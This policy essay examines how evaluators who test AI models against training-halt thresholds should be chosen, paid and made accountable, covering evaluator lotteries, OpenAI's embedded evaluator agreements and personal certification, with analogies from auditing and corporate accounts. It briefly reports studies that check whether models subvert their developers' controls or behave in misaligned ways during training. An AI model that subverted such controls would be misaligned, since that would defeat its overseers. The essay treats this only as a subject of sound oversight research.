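Counting the highest score makes it much harder for a dangerous model to get through, but it also stops more models that are below the threshold. A majority vote among three evaluators cuts the chance of a mistaken halt from 24% for a single test to 15%. It hardly helps catch the dangerous model, because three of the five evaluators use the ordinary harness and will often outvote the others. The regulator could instead keep counting the highest score and test with more tasks, which would reduce mistaken halts but use up the secret pool faster.

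Alternatively, every evaluator could follow the same registered protocol. The chance of a halt would then be 41% or 87%, depending on the harness the protocol specified and not on which evaluator was drawn. A lottery still has some value in the open search that follows the fixed test, because no protocol can specify how inventive an evaluator should be.

### How developers choose evaluators now

AI companies still choose their own outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's practice of inviting external experts to test its models. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access to the company. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations it had selected.

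- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists its questions, which include whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' controls and whether models do so during internal use.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still depended on agreement about its scope.
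- Transluce, a research laboratory, is spending about six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire, whose researchers study the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

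None of the four is certifying whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so the agreements are weak evidence of how developers would behave under a halt rule. But they show how much a developer can decide when it controls who is invited. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams and can choose which employees they speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo's assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on the approved list.

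OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. A company also has good reasons to vet people who will see its source code. Tomek Korbak, a dismissed member of OpenAI's safety staff who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

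Some terms protect the evaluators. According to Apollo's account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The newsletter also repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator whose client might buy it has much more at stake than the next contract, and assigning evaluators by lot wouldn't change that.

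Two months earlier, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
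3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to narrow and time-limited redaction.
4. Companies shouldn't be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding arrangements should give evaluators confidence that their money will continue.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

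A company could meet all of these conditions and still choose its evaluators. The ban on payment that depends on the findings protects an evaluator's current contract. The fourth condition comes closest to protecting future contracts, but the signatories don't say who would provide the funding. A company that stopped inviting an evaluator after an unflattering report could say that it wanted fresh expertise, which would be hard to disprove.

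A developer's right to reject people could also undo the effect of a lottery. In the running example, a developer that could strike one of the five evaluators would remove one of the two with the better harness, and the average chance of a halt would fall from 59% to 52%. With two strikes it would remove both, and the chance would return to 41%. A veto over individual staff could have the same effect, because the developer could accept the organisation and turn away the people who know how to build the better harness. To prevent this, a security agency could vet everyone in the pool before the draw, when nobody knows which developer they will test.

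### Paying from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from companies without using a lottery. Under their plan, the law would require AI companies to pay fees into a common fund, whose administrator would select, assign and pay the IVOs. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help govern the administrator. Kalkar and colleagues base the compulsory fees partly on the American system for overseeing company auditors, which charges the audited companies.

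IVOs would bid for work by submitting an evaluation plan. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest, would check competence, security and staffing before comparing costs. If several bidders qualified, the committee would choose among them by transparent rotation or competitive selection. A company could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't name a replacement. The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed each stage and would not need to see the findings, since seeing them might affect the administrator's impartiality.

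The plan has most of the parts of the Gujarat package, including central payment and a reserve to pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. Unlike that package, it would count the oversight body's reviews of an IVO's earlier work in selection, so an evaluator who searched carefully could win more tests. That answers the objection about quality, but it recreates a weaker version of the old problem, because an IVO would have a reason to please the committee. A government that didn't want its leading company to stop could pressure the committee instead of five separate evaluators.

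A regulator could combine committee selection with a lottery by letting the committee decide which bids are good enough and drawing lots among those. It could also give better evaluators more tickets. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned factories to each audit firm in proportion to its capacity, and a halt rule could assign evaluations in proportion to scores on blind proficiency tests.

### Continuity, and who fills the pool

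Changing evaluators often, whether by lottery or rotation, means losing their familiarity with a developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments inside AI companies run continuously, so that evaluators can follow changes and check whether corrections still work. They add that this familiarity helps evaluators respond faster after an incident. A newly drawn team would have to learn the systems each time, and might miss something its predecessor would have recognised.

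Drawing one evaluator for an entire training run avoids this, but a single draw then decides who runs every test. In the running example, there is a 60% chance that an evaluator with the ordinary harness would run all ten tests. If the regulator drew again for each checkpoint, the chance of ordinary evaluators running all ten would be 0.6%. Drawing two evaluators and replacing one at a time would always leave somebody who already knows the developer's systems.

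A lottery may achieve less when so few organisations can do the work. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were active in the study, whereas Connecticut's pilot programme allows at most five IVOs, and a biology test might attract two qualified bidders. Even with two, each would get about half the tests whatever it reported, so its next contract would no longer depend on its last result. But the lottery would lose most of its surprise, because a developer could prepare its model for both harnesses and stay on good terms with both teams. The Forum's ban on other significant business would therefore matter more in a small pool than in a large one.

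The greater danger is that somebody shapes the pool before the draw. If the designation body admitted three more evaluators who used the ordinary harness, the average chance of a halt would fall from 59% to 52%, the same result as if the developer had struck one of the better evaluators. All three might meet every formal requirement. No criteria for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so whoever writes the first ones will have wide discretion.

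A developer may also be able to choose between pools of evaluators. In 2021, one federal judge in Waco, Texas, received almost a quarter of all new US patent lawsuits, because companies that sued there could be sure of getting him. In July 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that Waco's patent cases be assigned at random among twelve judges. Filings there fell, and a neighbouring Texas district, where plaintiffs could still predict their judge fairly well, later received the most patent cases. If several states or countries ran their own lotteries for AI tests, a developer might move its training to whichever had the most lenient pool.

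An entry test could make the pool harder to manipulate. The regulator would give every applicant a model with a known hidden ability and admit only those that found it. In the running example, this might exclude the three evaluators with the ordinary harness, and the chance of a halt would then be 87% whichever of the remaining two was drawn. But the pool would have only two members, and whoever chose the hidden ability would decide which skills an evaluator needed to get in.

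## Requiring an official to sign personally

No matter who designs the test or is randomly assigned to run it, someone has to state whether the model has reached the threshold. Under a personal certification requirement, a named official signs that statement and is personally accountable if it turns out to be false.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. In his view, blaming whoever is in charge, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

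Splitting a test among separate bodies makes the problem worse, because each body can blame another when an error like the bug on the three networks comes out. A personal signature is meant to fix this by making one person responsible for the whole result.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. This makes it harder for a certifier to plead ignorance. They may have had no way to foresee this bug, but could have asked whether anyone had run the known solutions that morning.

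Thompson is also wary of leaders who "take responsibility" after a disaster, because they usually suffer few consequences and the search for others at fault often stops. He would instead appoint overseers before anything goes wrong and make them accountable for monitoring how the organisation works and correcting its defects. He concedes that this involves even more people, though with more precisely defined duties. A certifier who can reject a test specification or order a rerun resembles his overseer, while one who only receives a finished score is closer to the leader who accepts blame afterwards.

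### What a signature commits the signer to

A person can sign to attest to facts, as a witness does with a statement about what they saw. The certifier of a halt test might attest that the evaluator ran the registered plan, that the logs are complete and that 46 of 100 attempts succeeded.

A signature can also accept liability. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend doesn't, but doesn't claim to know much about the friend's finances. A certifier could likewise accept a penalty for any false certificate, however careful they had been.

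Some signatures only make public who signed a document. The company heads who signed the White House accord, for example, might be embarrassed if they broke its promises, but the accord is not a law, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it sets no legal penalty.

Lawmakers need to say which of these they want. They also need to say what the signer is vouching for, since "the model scored 46%" is much easier to vouch for than "the model cannot do this".

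### The signer's own threshold

An official who must sign personally can still make all the choices described so far and certify either result, but has something to lose by choosing wrongly.

Suppose that wrongly certifying "not reached" costs the signer nine times as much as wrongly certifying "reached", counting fines, lost work and damage to their reputation. Let p be the chance, in the signer's honest opinion, that the model has reached the threshold. Signing "not reached" then has an expected cost of 9 × p, and signing "reached" has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). The signer does better with "not reached" only when

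9p < 1 − p, so p < 10%

If a false "not reached" costs N and a false "reached" costs R, the dividing line is R ÷ (R + N).

In the running example, the model succeeded in 46 of 100 attempts, and the law halts training at 50. Suppose the certificate covers the model's true success rate, and the signer considered every possible rate equally likely before the test. The chance that the true rate is 50% or higher is then about 21%, so this signer would refuse to certify "not reached". The table shows the highest score at which signers facing different penalties would agree to certify this.

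| Cost of a false "not reached" compared with a false "reached" | Chance of "reached" the signer will tolerate | Highest score out of 100 for signing "not reached" |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as much | Under 90% | 56 |
| The same | Under 50% | 49 |
| 9 times as much | Under 10% | 43 |
| 99 times as much | Under 1% | 38 |

The penalties therefore create a second threshold that isn't written in the law. Legislators might want one as a safety margin, but they could also create one by accident by copying the penalties from another statute.

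An official who attests only to the measured score and the procedure has less reason to move the threshold. For that official, p is the chance that the record is wrong, and a score of 46 is below a threshold of 50 whatever the model's true ability. But then nobody vouches that the evaluator tried hard enough to find the model's best performance.

A large penalty for wrongly clearing a model has much less effect if nobody looks for such errors, because the signer also considers the chance of being found out. That chance is much higher for a mistaken halt, since the developer will look for the error. Suppose people discover 90% of false "reached" certificates and 10% of false "not reached" ones. The expected penalties for the two errors are then equal, at 1 × 0.9 and 9 × 0.1, so the probability above which the signer does better to certify "reached" rises from 10% to 50%. If random retests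 of saved checkpoints raised the second detection rate to 50%, it would fall to about 17%.

### Executives who certify company accounts

US law requires senior executives to certify their companies' accounts personally. In June 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed a month later, made certification permanent. With each quarterly and annual report, both officers must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and doing so wilfully carries up to twenty years and $5 million.

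Investors seem to have learned little from the first certificates. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the market largely did not react to certification under the 2002 order. However, *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that shares in 42 large banking companies rose when their executives certified. Banks are hard for outsiders to understand, which may explain the difference, and unfinished AI models are even harder to understand.

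Managers also changed how they made profits look better. A company can adjust its accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or change what it does, for example by cutting research spending just before the year ends. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that adjusting estimates increased steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed and then declined, while changing operations had been declining and then increased.

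Executives' discretion appears to have shifted to decisions that the signature doesn't cover. An executive who cuts research can truthfully certify the accounts, just as a tester with a poor harness can truthfully certify the score. But the law also created a new regulator for auditors and required new checks on internal controls, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signatures.

The criminal penalties also have limits. In 2003, prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, with offences that included certifying false accounts. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said he hadn't known about it, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. When a certificate covers only what the signer knows, the signer has a reason to avoid learning too much.

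### Audit partners who sign in their own names

An audit is closer to a capability test because an outsider signs the report. British accounting firms used to sign audit reports in the firm's name only. For financial years ending from April 2009 onward, the partner who led the audit also had to sign in their own name.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared audits before and after partners had to sign the audit report. Afterwards, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation, and fewer companies narrowly met a profit target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts, and audit fees rose. These changes suggest that partners worked harder or became more cautious once their names were on the report.

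Britain introduced the requirement during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Carcello and Li tried to allow for this by comparing British companies with companies abroad. But Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, found no improvement after the Netherlands introduced a similar rule.

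American regulators chose a weaker rule than requiring a personal signature. Since the end of January 2017, accounting firms have had to name each audit's lead partner in a public form, but the firm still signs the report. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Cunningham, Li and colleagues measured the changes in audits under the new rule against those in several comparison groups and found little evidence that naming partners had improved audits or raised fees.

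Perhaps signing affects people more than having their name in a database. Greater legal liability probably doesn't explain the British result, because British law states that signing does not add to a partner's civil liability. The American rule may also have added little because auditors were already inspected regularly. A halt rule would start without such inspection, so requiring a signature could bring a modest benefit, but the evidence doesn't show that it would.

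### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, a popular study suggested that a signature could make people more honest without any penalty for lying. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) argued that people cheat less if they sign a promise of honesty before filling out a form instead of afterwards. In one of the laboratory experiments, 37% of people who signed first overstated their results on a paid puzzle task, compared with 79% of those who signed last. In a field study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, which affects what they pay. Those who signed at the top of the form reported about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

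The same researchers, with two colleagues, later tried to repeat the result. *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five variations on the original experiments with 4,559 people, then a pre-registered repeat of a laboratory experiment with 1,235. Signing first made no difference. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data in the 2012 paper were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper.

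This episode removes the best evidence that certifiers can be made more careful simply by moving the signature line. It doesn't show that signatures are useless, because neither paper tested one with serious consequences.

### The qualified person in medicine

European medicine makers have faced a stricter requirement since the 1970s. Every manufacturer in the European Union must have at least one "qualified person", normally with a degree in pharmacy or a related science and practical experience of testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, this person certifies in a register that the company made and tested it as the law and the medicine's authorisation require. Regulators can inspect the register and suspend a qualified person who neglects these duties.

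The qualified person often works for the manufacturer and can rely on colleagues' records instead of repeating each test. The authorisation already fixes the specification, much as a registered plan would. The rule's benefits are hard to measure because it applies to all manufacturers, which leaves no obvious control group.

The part most worth copying is that a batch can't be sold until someone certifies it. Under the halt rule described so far, training stops only after someone certifies "reached", so a certifier who delays, falls ill or resigns lets it continue. The law could reverse this by allowing training to go past each checkpoint only with a signed certificate of "not reached". But a frightened or hostile certifier could then stop a company by doing nothing. The law could require anyone who refuses to sign to name, within a few days, the specific fact they can't confirm, and give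 the evaluator a deadline to settle it.

### Signatures in AI law

An early draft of California's AI bill SB 1047, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required AI developers to certify their compliance each year, with the chief technology officer or someone more senior signing under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August 2024, after industry objections.

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that passed still required the officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance to the state's Attorney General. The statement had to describe how the officer had checked compliance and which materials they had reviewed. The lead outside auditor also had to sign the annual audit report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

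The executive's signature would have covered the safety protocol that the bill required developers to write. The protocol had to include a testing procedure and the conditions under which the developer would shut everything down, including training. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. But the developer would have written the protocol itself, so the executive could truthfully have certified compliance with weak shutdown conditions.

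SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The duty falls on the company, and the law doesn't appear to require an officer's signature. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American laws and bills on AI auditors up to October 2026, and they don't list a signature requirement among the main provisions. The European Union's AI Act does require a named person to sign a declaration of conformity for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That signature covers the Act's requirements for a product and doesn't trigger a halt.

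### Shielding evaluators instead

Some lawmakers instead propose protecting evaluators from lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would give independent verification organisations immunity from suit except for wilful misconduct. The FRONTIER AI Act takes a similar approach. It was introduced in July 2026 and then went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A PolicyRisk summary describes broad immunity for licensed organisations, with a narrow right to sue over deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. These organisations could still lose their licence for a material misrepresentation.

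There are good reasons for a liability shield. A non-profit with a few dozen staff could not pay for a disaster costing billions, and no insurer is likely to cover one. The bill would also give an evaluator seven days to deliver an opinion after the developer responds to an assessment, and few people would risk their savings on an opinion written that quickly. If only reckless or very rich organisations were willing to sign, there would be even fewer evaluators.

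Charnock and colleagues add that legal risk can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. They propose a "safe harbour" clause in the contract, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Companies already make similar promises to outside researchers who look for security flaws. The protection would end if evaluators went beyond the agreed methods, but that boundary is hard to define precisely.

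The signer's incentives support their concern. A developer can sue over a mistaken halt, but a mistaken clearance has no victims yet when the official signs, and people harmed later may never be able to prove what caused their loss. If a lawsuit made a false "reached" nine times as bad for the signer as a false "not reached", the signer in the earlier example would clear models scoring as high as 56.

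The case against a shield is that an immune signer may have nothing to lose. With both penalties close to zero, the signer's choice depends on other pressures, such as friendship with the developer's staff or hopes of a job there. An exception for wilful misconduct would cover an invented score but rarely a half-hearted search for the model's abilities, because the victims would have to prove that the evaluator had held back deliberately.

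These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the contractual safe harbour stops only the developer from suing evaluators, whereas the proposed immunity would also block most claims by victims. A halt rule could bar developers' lawsuits and protect honest mistakes of judgement, while letting a regulator fine or disqualify a certifier who misstates a fact they could have checked. The regulator would have to apply similar penalties to false certificates of either kind, or the signer's private threshold would move again. The employer must also be barred from paying the fine.

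### Signing without checking

People who sign many documents often stop reading them. Around 2010, American courts learned that mortgage companies had employees signing foreclosure papers in bulk, a practice known as robo-signing. One employee, Jeffrey Stephan, testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month without checking the facts he was swearing to. The legal penalties for false statements had not prevented this, because hardly anyone had checked whether the statements were true. An official who certified ten checkpoints for each of a dozen companies would also be tempted to sign without checking, though less strongly.

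Senior signers also pass the work down. The head of a company with 100,000 employees can't check its accounts alone, so many American companies ask division managers to sign internal certificates, and those managers ask their own staff to do the same. These sub-certificates help investigators by recording who knew what. But if the certifier of a halt test relies on an evaluator's certificate that the logs are complete, and the evaluator relies on one from a computing provider, the problem of many hands returns, because the final signer can honestly say they knew of no error.

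A halt rule could require the certifier to do some checks personally, such as reading ten randomly chosen logs and watching the known solutions run. SB 1047's requirement to list the materials reviewed would help, because an inspector could compare the list with the access records.

### Caution, pressure and immunity

Signers can also become too careful. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies reported more cautiously after their executives had to certify the accounts, recognising losses more quickly than gains. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, found that American companies cut back on investment and research compared with British and Canadian ones. Much else changed between the periods these studies compare, but their results fit the pattern in the table,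 where heavier penalties for one kind of error lead signers to make more of the other.

Extra caution won't necessarily favour a halt, though some people would welcome it in a halt rule. Stopping a training run causes an immediate, visible loss to a known company, so an official under pressure can feel safer leaving things as they are.

A named signer is also easy for a company or government to find and pressure. A halt could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars and embarrass a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings, but they warn that this person may have reasons to play down bad news or may lack the authority to act on it. They therefore want a way to take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body.

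The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how an organisation can get around a signer who refuses. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, and NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it. A vice president in Utah signed it instead and faxed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

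McDonald's refusal had no effect because someone else was allowed to sign. A halt rule should therefore name any substitute in advance and make the first official's written refusal part of the public record. A fixed term in office and a ban on later jobs with the developers would make the certifier harder to pressure. Requiring two signatures would spread the pressure, but each signer could assume the other had checked.

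Legal immunity would be a further problem with an international certifier. A 1946 convention protects United Nations officials from legal action over what they say, write and do in their official roles, and other international bodies have similar arrangements. In 2016, an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by Haitian cholera victims against the UN and two of its senior officials, over an epidemic that peacekeepers had brought to Haiti. Without immunity, a government could arrest an inspector whose findings it disliked. But if an official of an international AI agency signed a false certificate, courts could do nothing unless the agency waived the immunity, and it might be reluctant to expose its own mistakes. A treaty could oblige the agency to waive immunity for certificates that an official knew to be false. An official who signed a false certificate through carelessness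 would mainly risk losing their job.
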